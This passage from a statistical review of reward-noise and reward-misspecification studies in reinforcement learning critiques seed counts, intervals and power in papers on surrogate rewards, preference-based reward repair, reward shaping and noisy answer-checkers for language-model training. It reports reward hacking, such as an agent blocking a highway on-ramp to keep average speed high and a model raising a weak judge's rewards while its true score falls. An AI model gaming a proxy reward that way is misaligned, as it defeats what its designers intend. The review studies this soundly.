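k = 1 − ω − ω/(m − 1)

where m is the number of intervals. With six intervals and a noise rate of 0.7, k is 0.16. The surrogate reward divides by k, which makes the noise 6.25 times larger. Setting the scale factor to 0.16 would cancel this stretching and leave essentially the noisy reward plus a constant. On HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, a constant doesn't change which policy is best (this reference's own calculation).

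A suitable scale factor should therefore let the surrogate reward do about as well as uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah. In the earlier version of the study, the surrogate reward with the known matrix averaged −13.6 in this setting, and uncorrected PPO averaged 365.2. That gap is more likely to come from the size of the rewards, or the network's difficulty with the added constant, than from a flaw in the idea of removing bias. The factor of 0.16 comes from the confusion matrix, which this baseline already uses, so choosing it would not require access to the true reward.

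Extra seeds can even make such a comparison more misleading. Suppose two methods perform equally well when properly tuned, but a bad scale setting lowers one method's score by 400 points. With a standard deviation of 982 points in both arms, the results would be as follows (this reference's calculation).

| Seeds per arm | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the 95% interval contains the fair difference |
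|---|---|---|
| 5 | 621 | about 90% |
| 50 | 196 | about 48% |
| 500 | 62 | almost 0% |

The interval narrows around the wrong value. To avoid this, a researcher could give every method the same number of tuning runs, choose the settings from those runs, and then train with new seeds for the final comparison. This would not show how someone without access to the true reward should tune the methods, so the study should also report results for a range of scale factors.

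A proper retest of the surrogate reward might not change the overall ranking much. On HalfCheetah, good tuning would mainly bring the surrogate reward up to PPO's level, which was far below the critic's at high noise rates. A retest could matter more on Hopper and Walker2d, because the correction also removes the constant that rewards the agent for staying upright.

The critic also has systematic failures. In the earlier version, the critic that was given the intervals averaged only 679.4 on HalfCheetah at a noise rate of 0.1, with a standard error of 4.4. Chen and colleagues suspect that it predicted the same interval for every situation, because nearly all the early rewards fell into one interval. The runs had similar scores because they failed in the same way, so the small standard error shows only that the result is repeatable, not that the method worked.

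The noise in the 48 settings also favours the critic because it moves rewards by whole intervals and leaves the true interval the most common, as the critic assumes. The earlier version also tested 48 settings with Gaussian and uniform noise, where the general critic won or tied in 27 and the average predictor won or tied in 24. A lead of three settings is not significant in a sign test, regardless of how many settings the two methods tied in.

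## Repairing and shaping imperfect rewards in control tasks

The reward estimators in the previous section rely on errors varying from one visit to the next. Systematic error is the same every time, so averaging can't remove it, and longer training gives the agent more time to exploit it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies four tasks with this problem. In one, an agent controls self-driving cars merging onto a highway, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. It learns to block the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but stops other cars from joining. The simulator measures speed correctly, but the designer wanted short journeys.

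Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) call an imperfect reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true reward. The highway reward is hackable by this definition, but a reward with additive noise that averages zero is not, because the noise leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged.

Some systematic errors, however, are harmless or even helpful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with a single decision. Errors in the reward for behaviour that the agent almost never tries hardly matter. Under-rewarding mediocre behaviour can even speed up learning, because the agent might otherwise get stuck on it for a long time. The effect of a systematic error therefore depends on the agent's initial behaviour as well as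 on the size of the error.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it.

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this agent and from a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human drivers.
3. Ask which episode in each pair is better. In the experiments, a program answers using the true reward, with some random mistakes.
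4. Fit a neural network whose output, added to the original reward, agrees with the answers. Then return to step 1.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so PBRR penalises any correction to episodes that the original reward already ranked correctly. Where the original ranking was wrong, PBRR penalises changes to the better episode, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits reward functions that score bad behaviour too highly.

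Suppose the designer's reward ranks option A first and D second, but D is the best option and A is poor. The reference policy chooses B. One comparison shows that B is better than A, so PBRR lowers A's reward and the agent switches to D. The method can also stop too early. Once the agent picks an option better than B, further comparisons agree with the reward, so the agent may never find an even better one.

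The other three tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and watering tomatoes in a grid world. Scores are scaled so that the reference policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three seeds per method and report that PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative on all four tasks.

### From three seeds to nine

They then ran six more seeds for PBRR and the four rival methods that learn from preferences. With nine seeds, the IQM drops the two best and two worst runs and averages the other five. The 95% intervals come from 50,000 bootstrap resamples.

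PBRR significantly outperformed every competing method in at least one round of comparisons on the pandemic, insulin and grid-world tasks, but not on the traffic task. No competing method significantly outperformed PBRR on any task once the comparisons had begun.

Going from three to nine seeds per arm lowers the smallest gap that a t-test on normally distributed scores can detect with 80% power from 3.1 standard deviations to 1.4 (this reference's own calculation). But to save computing time, the rerun with more seeds covered fewer rounds on every task except the grid world, so the claim that PBRR ends up at least as good as its rivals on the other three tasks is still based on three seeds.

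"At least one round" is also a lenient standard, because every round adds another chance of a false positive. This matters less if each test is strict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues seem to judge significance by whether two intervals overlap, which is stricter than a 5% test, but bootstrap intervals from nine runs are somewhat too narrow, which makes the test less strict. By this reference's own calculation, the two effects together give a threshold of about p = 0.02 for ordinary means.

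The nine seeds include the original three, so the rerun is not an independent test. If luck had inflated PBRR's average lead by 0.3 in the first three runs, that luck would still inflate the nine-run average by 0.1. Analysing the six new seeds separately would avoid this bias.

The IQM can also hide failed runs. There may be some here, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the scores on several tasks as heavy-tailed or split into two groups. If a method fails in 20% of runs, a nine-seed IQM includes no failed runs 74% of the time (this reference's own calculation). Since they also claim that PBRR is more stable than the methods it is compared with, a count of failed runs would be more informative.

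### Do the other comparisons favour PBRR?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even the comparisons that did not reach significance favour PBRR, because its IQM was at least as high as every other method's on all four tasks in every round from the second on.

This is some evidence that PBRR is better on average across the tasks. If all five methods were equally good, PBRR would have the highest IQM on all four tasks in a given round only once in 625 experiments. But the significant results on three tasks are already evidence against the methods being equally good. The result on traffic is still in doubt, because PBRR would come first there by chance one time in five.

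Leading in many rounds adds less evidence than it appears to, because the rounds are not independent. Each round reuses all the earlier answers from the same seed, so a seed with lucky early comparisons may stay ahead. We can't tell how much the extra rounds add without knowing how strongly scores are correlated between rounds. The choice to start from the second round also suggests that a rival was ahead on at least one task after the first.

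The size of each lead also matters. An observed lead of one standard error is at most 1.65 times as likely under any particular true lead as under no difference (this reference's own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors). Some leads may be significant even though the intervals overlap, and an interval for each difference would show which ones are.

The results on the traffic task are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for PBRR, no difference or a modest disadvantage. They also don't show that PBRR "matches" its strongest rival there, because that is a claim of equivalence. With nine seeds per arm, the 90% interval for a difference in means extends 0.82 standard deviations either way (this reference's own calculation), so even a measured difference of zero would support equivalence only with a margin wider than that.

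### A higher score or a smaller loss

PBRR's main results are higher scores from the same flawed reward, which doesn't establish that PBRR loses less than other methods when conditions get worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the simulated answers noisier on the grid-world task, but only for PBRR. Its score held up after a slight increase in noise and fell after a large one. With the slight increase, a pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time would be labelled correctly 88% of the time (this reference's own calculation). Without the other methods' scores under added noise, we can't tell which method tolerates noise best.

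Comparing losses takes four arms, since each of two methods, A and B, needs a clean arm and a perturbed arm. The quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

D = (clean A − perturbed A) − (clean B − perturbed B)

The variances of independent averages add up, whether the averages are added or subtracted. If single runs have standard deviation σ in every arm and each arm has n seeds, each average has variance σ²/n. A simple difference between two arms therefore has variance 2σ²/n, and D has variance 4σ²/n. Taking square roots gives

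SE(simple difference) = σ√(2/n)

SE(D) = 2σ/√n = √2 × SE(simple difference)

Putting 4σ² in place of 2σ² in the earlier sample-size formula gives

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4σ² / Δ²

where Δ is now the difference between the two losses. This is twice as many seeds per arm as a simple difference of the same size needs. Because there are also twice as many arms, the total number of runs is four times as large.

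Suppose noise lowers one method's score by 20% and another's by 10%. Given the PPO spreads used earlier to plan seed counts, detecting the 10-point difference between these losses would take about 472 seeds per arm on HalfCheetah, 126 on Hopper and 208 on Walker2d (this reference's own calculation). With four arms, since each method is run with and without noise, HalfCheetah alone would need 1,888 runs.

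Testing each method's loss separately does not show whether the methods differ, because one of two nearly equal losses can be significant and the other nonsignificant.

### Treating equivalent rewards as one

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) claims a smaller loss. It is a work in reward-robust RL, which trains an agent to do well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. An imagined adversary searches the set for that reward.

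Many rewards in such a set differ without changing which policy is best. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

For a given starting state, every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, if two actions lead to the same next state, rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 are equivalent to rewards of 0.6 and 0.9, because only the 0.3 difference matters.

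Liu and colleagues group equivalent rewards and keep one representative of each group, so the adversary doesn't move needlessly between them. They prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, so any improvement must come from easier learning rather than a different goal.

In practice, a small neural network learns the potentials, and PPO trains on the reward minus the shaping term. The baselines are PPO with an entropy term, which encourages varied actions, and PPO with a KL term, which penalises departures from a reference policy. Earlier theory links both terms to reward-robust training.

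Liu and colleagues used five seeds per condition and tested each agent for 100 episodes. With the original reward, the new method had the higher average in all 16 comparisons across eight tasks and both versions. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would have the higher average in all 16 about once in 33,000 experiments (this reference's own calculation). However, the settings for the learned potentials varied by task, and choosing them by final score would favour the new method on every task.

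### Losses under shifted rewards

For the four running and walking robots, Liu and colleagues also trained agents on a shifted reward. Whenever the true reward was zero or negative, they added a random amount, whose average varied between conditions. With an average of 3, a backward step with a true reward of −0.5 receives about 2.5, more than a forward step with a true reward of 1. The shift is almost entirely systematic, since its random part has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. On Reacher, they trained on the original reward and moved the target during testing, so the performance loss there does not come from training on a wrong reward.

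The next table shows how far scores fall from the original reward to an average shift of 3 (for Reacher, a target moved by 0.1). All figures are this reference's calculations from the averages and 95% intervals that Liu and colleagues report. A positive difference means that the new method's score fell less.

| Task and version | Baseline's loss | New method's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
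| Hopper, entropy | 1,718 (59%) | 927 (29%) | 791 ± 190 |
| Hopper, KL | 1,363 (47%) | 611 (19%) | 752 ± 357 |
| Walker2d, entropy | 3,121 (109%) | 3,574 (106%) | −453 ± 424 |
| Walker2d, KL | 2,152 (80%) | 2,844 (79%) | −692 ± 529 |
| HalfCheetah, entropy | 1,700 (123%) | 1,764 (108%) | −64 ± 32 |
| HalfCheetah, KL | 1,712 (108%) | 3,398 (103%) | −1,686 ± 74 |
| Humanoid, entropy | 84 (18%) | 59 (12%) | 25 ± 43 |
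| Humanoid, KL | 47 (13%) | 52 (12%) | −5 ± 47 |
| Reacher, entropy | 0.07 | 0.97 | −0.90 ± 2.46 |
| Reacher, KL | 0.45 | 0.77 | −0.32 ± 2.46 |

(Percentages are of each method's own score with the original reward, and a loss above 100% means that the score fell below zero. The ± figures combine the four reported interval widths as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method degrades less than the baseline. It lost fewer points in only three of the ten comparisons, and the difference was clear only on Hopper. Its percentage loss was smaller in all eight comparisons on the running and walking robots, but often by very little.

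Absolute and percentage losses rank the two methods differently because the new method usually started higher. On HalfCheetah with KL, it fell from 3,288 to −110, while the baseline fell from 1,583 to −129. The new method lost more points but a smaller percentage of its starting score, an advantage that matters little in practice when both agents failed completely.

The new method had the higher average under the shifted reward in all ten comparisons. That difference supports the claim that it scores higher, but it doesn't show that the method protects against wrong rewards, because a better learner's score can drop just as much as a worse one's and still be higher.

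One ablation gives more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. On Walker2d with shifted rewards, Liu and colleagues gradually added the removed shaping term back. The average score fell at every step, from −188 without the term to −260 with all of it. If the five conditions were equal, this exact order would occur by chance in one of every 120 experiments on average. Still, the total difference is 72 points on a task where the baseline scores 2,862 with the original reward.

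### What five seeds could detect

With five seeds per arm, a t-test has 80% power to detect a difference of 2.0 standard deviations between two arms, or a difference of differences of 2.7 standard deviations across four. (The ratio is slightly below √2 because four arms give a better estimate of the spread than two.) If the agents varied as much as the PPO agents used earlier for planning, the two losses would have to differ by 53% of the clean score on Hopper, 69% on Walker2d and 103% on HalfCheetah for the test to have the same power (this reference's own calculations).

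The reported intervals imply much better precision, but still not enough on some tasks. Multiplying a ± figure in the table by 2.80/1.96, or 1.43, gives the smallest difference detectable with 80% power. For Humanoid with KL, this is 68 points, but the baseline lost only 47, so the experiment would probably not have detected the new method's advantage even if that method had lost nothing. On Reacher, the detectable difference is 3.5 points, many times the baseline's loss.

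The intervals may also be too narrow. On HalfCheetah, the entropy baseline averaged 1,386.73 ± 21.84. If that interval was calculated from five seeds, single runs had a standard deviation of about 25 points, or 2% of the mean, compared with 39% for PPO in the earlier 50-seed experiment. If it was calculated from all 500 test episodes as if they were independent, the standard deviation between episodes was about 249 points, or 18% (this reference's own calculations). The second explanation seems more likely, although agents that all learn the same mediocre way of running could also score very similarly.

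The Hopper result depends on which reading is right. With the earlier PPO spread of 540 points, the losses would have to differ by about 1,020 points to be significant, so the measured differences of 791 and 752 would not be. Liu and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the average score of each of the five agents in every arm.

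## Noisy answer-checking in language-model training: conflicting results from few runs

In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known solution or coding tasks with tests. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of responses, often 16, and the checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A wrong reward reverses some of these signs. It can come from the checker or from an error in the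 answer key, which rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares text and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal.

Few researchers repeat these experiments often. One training run in Plesner and colleagues' study took about 64 hours of computing on a high-end GPU, far longer than Chen and colleagues' runs on simulated robots.

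### Four studies and their error bars

The dispute began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen models on answer keys meant to be entirely wrong. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the models' final accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, was within 5% of that reached by training on correct answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive* replies to that result and finds no safe level of noise. Two other papers from 2026 report that training can tolerate noise.

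| Study | Model and task | Wrong rewards | Loss relative to clean training | Training runs per setting | What the error bars measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Noisy Data is Destructive* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | The model's own wrong answers, rechecked | 1.5% at 10% noise, 9.8% at 100% | Not stated | Not explained |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters; maths, science, graph puzzles | The model's most common wrong answer | Small up to 30%; Qwen still improves at 70% in maths and science | Not stated in the main text | One standard deviation over "independent sampling" |
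| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | All rewards in a group flipped at once | 0.6 points at 20%, 2.0 at 30% | 3 to 6 | Spread between training runs |

(The percentages in the first row appear to be percentage points of accuracy, and the discussion below treats them that way.)

Only Plesner and colleagues' error bars measure how much results vary between training runs. The bands in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* probably measure variation across repeated answers from one trained model, since the paper scores each model on 16 sampled answers per problem.

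The claims also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. "Qwen still improves at 70%" compares a model with itself before training, whereas "no safe level" compares it with a model trained on correct answers, so both can be true. Even with every label wrong, the model in *Noisy Data is Destructive* scored higher than before training when it had one attempt per problem, though not when it had several. The claims do conflict at noise rates up to 30%, where one paper finds performance "close to" clean training and the other finds a measurable loss. If the loss grew linearly between the two ends of its range, it would be about 3.3 points at 30% noise (this reference's own calculation), which some readers would call close.

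### Were the wrong answers wrong?

*Noisy Data is Destructive* attributes the earlier result to correct answers in data that was supposed to be wrong. Of 20 supposedly wrong answers it examined from *Spurious Rewards*, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. To remove such answers, the researchers asked one language model to list every correct answer to each problem, compared the "wrong" answers against these lists, used a second model as a judge and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. In a final sample of 100, they found no errors by the judge, which by the rule of three puts its error rate below about 3%.

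Training on the cleaned set lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.0 points, at least 4 points more than the loss in *Spurious Rewards*. Contamination probably explains only part of that gap. With 16.4% of its answers correct, a set has a true noise rate of 83.6% rather than 100%, which accounts for about 1.5 points on the straight line used above. The relationship may not be linear, because a few correct answers could matter more when they are scarce. Seed variance could explain the remaining 2.5 points. If each of the four scores came from one run and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the code study below, the difference between the two losses would have a standard error of 2.6 points (this reference's own calculations).

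The accuracy lost to wrong answers also depends on when training stops. The model trained only on wrong answers reached peak accuracy at around step 200 and then got worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving until about step 600. A direct test of the contamination explanation would involve training models on the original and the cleaned wrong answers in the same setup, with several seeds each and the same stopping rule.

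The same problem may affect *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which replaces the correct answer with the model's most common answer that fails the check. If the answer key is incomplete or the checker misses equivalent forms, that common answer may well be right. If 16% of the replacements were right, a stated noise rate of 70% would really be 59%.

### Differences that come from the model

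Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two models with correct, random and incorrect rewards and tested them on maths and logic problems. Some of their accuracy figures, in per cent, are below. SynLogic is a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, and Operation is a set of problems that define new mathematical symbols.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
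|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Incorrect rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 16.2 points and lowered Llama's by 6.1. Seed variance is unlikely to explain this 22-point gap. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of 7.1, about a third of the gap. It would take many more runs to tell whether the half-point gap between random and incorrect rewards is more than seed variance.

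Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the model can already do the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. They argue that almost any reward can bring out a skill the model already has, but that only correct rewards can teach it a new one. Memorised test questions, which earlier researchers suspected were behind Qwen's good results, can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also improved under incorrect rewards on Operation problems, whose text neither model could complete. Qwen could complete the text of MATH-500 problems word for word 21% of the time when given the first 60%. One exception to the pattern is a set of counterfactual reasoning problems that Wu and colleagues count among Qwen's strengths, where incorrect rewards lowered its score from 17.2 to 12.8.

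*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that Llama got worse when at least half the labels were wrong. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, let a small Llama model improve even with 70% wrong labels. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone helped much less. The difference between Qwen and Llama thus seems to come from their earlier training.

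Qwen still did worse with incorrect rewards than with correct ones, gaining only 54% as much on MATH-500 (this reference's own calculation from the table). *Noisy Data is Destructive* found that a model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer, right or wrong, in a box. Some of the improvement that survives heavy noise may come from learning to present answers in the form the checker expects.

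### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

The kind of noise also differs between these studies. Plesner and colleagues gave the model 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and rewarded a program by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for every response in a group with probability p, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

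A flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage in the group. The average advantage is then

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the advantage without noise. At p = 0.2 the average is 0.6A and at p = 0.3 it is 0.4A, so the training signal is weaker but still points the right way. It vanishes only at p = 0.5. An error in the answer key doesn't average out like this. In *Noisy Data is Destructive*, the wrong answers were ones the model already favoured, and it collected 149% more reward from them than from correct answers. Training on them reinforces existing mistakes.

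Plesner and colleagues also kept one part of the reward free of noise by always giving −0.25 to responses without a code block. Many early responses ran out of space before producing any code, so the model could still learn from this penalty even when the test results were useless. This limits what their experiment can show about wholly unreliable checkers.

Flipping each response's reward independently does more damage than flipping a whole group's rewards together at the same rate. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and each reward flips with probability 0.1. On average, 3.6 correct responses and 1.2 wrong ones then receive a reward, so a quarter of the rewarded responses are wrong. If none of the 16 is correct, the model learns nothing from the group when its rewards are all clean or all flipped, because they are all equal. Independent flips would reward 1.6 wrong responses on average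 (this reference's own calculations).

The results agree with this reasoning, though they come from few runs. At 10% noise, flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score at the end of training by 0.1 points. Flipping whole responses lowered it by 2.1 points, and flipping single test results lowered it by 3.2. T-tests comparing four clean runs with two runs of each of these last two conditions give p-values of about 0.13 for whole responses and 0.05 for single test results (this reference's own calculation). Single runs of another model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with individual flips than with group flips.

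Real checkers make systematic errors, which can do much more harm than random ones. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score during training was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion, it was 0.704, and the judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell. Each result comes from a single run, but the 20-point loss is far larger than the spread between their clean runs. The smaller judge recognised over 90% of correct results, so training can suffer even when a checker rarely rejects good work.

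Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, describe damage that a noise study would miss if it measured only the share of problems solved. They trained code models using rewards based on tests of varying strictness. The looser rewards also accepted programs too slow for large inputs. On hard problems, the share of programs that passed the full tests hardly changed, but looser rewards produced more programs that ran out of time or memory, and stricter ones produced more wrong answers. They report that this trade-off held across seeds for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

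### What 37 training runs show

Plesner and colleagues' main experiment is the best replicated of these studies, with 37 runs across nine noise rates. They averaged each run's scores at two fixed points late in training to avoid picking its best moment. The clean runs averaged 0.890, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The table gives losses in percentage points, with gains shown as negative numbers.

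| Noise rate | Runs | Loss late in training | 95% interval | Loss at each run's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0.8 | −2.7 to 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | −1.8 to 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.6 | −1.8 to 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 4 | 2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 4 | 8.4 | 3.8 to 13.1 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 53.5 | −0.3 to 107.3 | 30.1 |

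Despite the title of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say that these intervals don't establish equivalence, and that they set no non-inferiority margin in advance. With a margin of 3 points, the model would count as robust at 20% noise but not at 5%, because the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is 2.4 points at 20% noise and 3.5 points at 5% (this reference's own calculations). The model would fail at the milder noise level because that condition had three runs instead of four, and those runs happened to vary more.

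The four lowest noise rates all show losses of 0.5 to 0.8 points, but these results are not independent because all four comparisons use the same four clean runs. Pooling the 17 runs at these rates gives a loss of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 0.9. Adding only noisy runs could not reduce the uncertainty below 1.3 points either way, so new clean runs would be the most useful addition (this reference's own calculations, assuming the same spread at every rate up to 30%).

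The last row of the table shows that a significance test can miss a large loss. The average loss was over 50 points, but the interval includes zero because the four runs had a standard deviation of 34 points, probably because some had collapsed and others had not. Taking each run's best score hides much of this variation, since a run can score well before it collapses.

At 25% and 30% noise, the best scores differ from the clean ones with p-values of 0.028 and 0.023. Neither difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight noise rates. The loss increases steadily from 20% noise upwards, which is better evidence of harm than either p-value.

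### How many runs depends on a spread few papers measure

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) puts the standard deviation between runs at about 5 points. For that standard deviation, the power formula gives 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. If the standard deviation is 1 point, detecting a 2-point loss requires only 4 seeds per arm by the formula, or 6 with the small-sample correction. The number of seeds needed to detect a 2-point difference therefore changes by a factor of 25 between these two standard deviations, and most RLVR papers don't report theirs.

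A standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs is imprecise. With three runs, its 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so a measured standard deviation of 4.4 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The next table applies this to Plesner and colleagues' figures. The intervals and seed counts are this reference's own calculations, which assume normally distributed scores and omit the small-sample correction.

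| Setting | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval | Seeds per arm to detect a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B, clean, end of training | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 3.8 | 2 (up to 57) |
| Qwen3 8B, clean, late in training | 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 8 (3 to 107) |
| Qwen3 8B, 0% to 30% noise pooled | 29 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 7 (4 to 14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean, end of training | 2 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 80 | 25 (5 or more) |

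The third row gives the only useful planning figure, and it applies to one model on one set of 90 test problems. Such figures can vary a lot even within a single project. In Verma's, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Verma had earlier concluded from a single seed that this format did not lower quality, but withdrew the claim after calculating how many seeds it needed.

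Given these spreads, the small losses in *Noisy Data is Destructive* look uncertain. Detecting its 1.5-point loss at 10% noise would take about 12 seeds per arm if the standard deviation is 1.3 points, and about 175 if it is 5 points. The steady fall in accuracy as noise increases is better evidence of harm, but it does not show at what noise level the harm begins.

*Noisy Data is Destructive* also concludes that improved algorithms do not undo the harm from noisy labels. With half the labels wrong, five variants of GRPO scored about as well as the ordinary version and 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. One variant corrects the training signal using the known noise rate, much as the surrogate reward does. This correction assumes random errors, but the errors here depended on the question, so its failure is plausible. Still, showing that a variant does not help takes the same kind of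 evidence as showing that noise does no harm. If each variant had one run and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the 95% interval for its advantage over GRPO would extend 3.6 points either way (this reference's own calculation), so a variant that recovered most of a 3-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

Testing several models can partly substitute for running several seeds. *Noisy Data is Destructive* includes an experiment with real annotation errors, in which models learned to turn questions into database queries. Two people corrected 600 training examples and found mistakes in 62% of them. Five models, from 32 to 685 billion parameters, all scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples. A paired t-test across the five models gives a p-value below 0.01, whatever the three differences between those extremes are (this reference's own calculation). This is good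 evidence that these errors do harm, even if each model was trained only once per dataset. It provides little evidence about lower error rates or other datasets.

A claim that reward noise hurts one algorithm less than another is harder to support. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to GRPO and reports that flipping 25% of rewards affects it less than GRPO. The paper's averages over four maths tests come from one seed per condition.

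| Method | Clean rewards | 25% flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 32.2 | 5.2 |
| VIMPO | 39.5 | 35.9 | 3.6 |

The two losses differ by 1.6 points. With one run in each of four arms and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, that difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. On AIME 2025, one of the four tests, both methods lost 5.9 points. Kang and colleagues also scored the noisy runs after 200 steps but the clean runs after full training, so the "loss" includes the effect of stopping early, which more seeds would not fix. Their results do suggest that VIMPO scores 3.7 points higher than GRPO under noise after 200 steps. That is about twice the standard error of 1.8, if the borrowed standard deviation applies.

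### Thirty questions

Many RLVR papers rely on AIME, a US mathematics competition with two 15-question exams a year. Each of a year's 30 questions is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points. Scores can change for reasons unrelated to training.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of ten questions, a 50% chance on another ten and a 10% chance on the last ten. Its expected score is 50%. If it answers each question once, the variance of its score is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions, divided by 30²:

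(10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.09) / 900 = 0.0048

The standard deviation is 6.9 percentage points, so the same model, tested twice, could easily score 43% and 57%. Averaging 16 answers per question divides the variance by 16 and reduces the standard deviation to 1.7 points.

More answers don't make the 30 questions more representative. If the competition had drawn 30 other questions from the same mixture, the expected score would have varied with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Much of this variation cancels out in a noise study, because both arms are tested on the same questions and tend to do worse on the same ones, but training-seed variance does not cancel. The first section's formula for runs and test episodes, A/R + E/(R × S), applies here with S as the number of answers per question. With A = 1.3², the variance between training runs in the code study, and E = 6.9², the standard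 error of the measured loss is as follows (this reference's own calculation).

| Training runs per arm | Answers per question | Standard error of the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.4 |

Extra answers are cheap and should come first. After 16 or so, only more training runs help much.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluate published reasoning models repeatedly with different random seeds. Those seeds change the models' answers, not their training, so the resulting spread can't replace the standard deviation between training runs when calculating how many training seeds a study needs.

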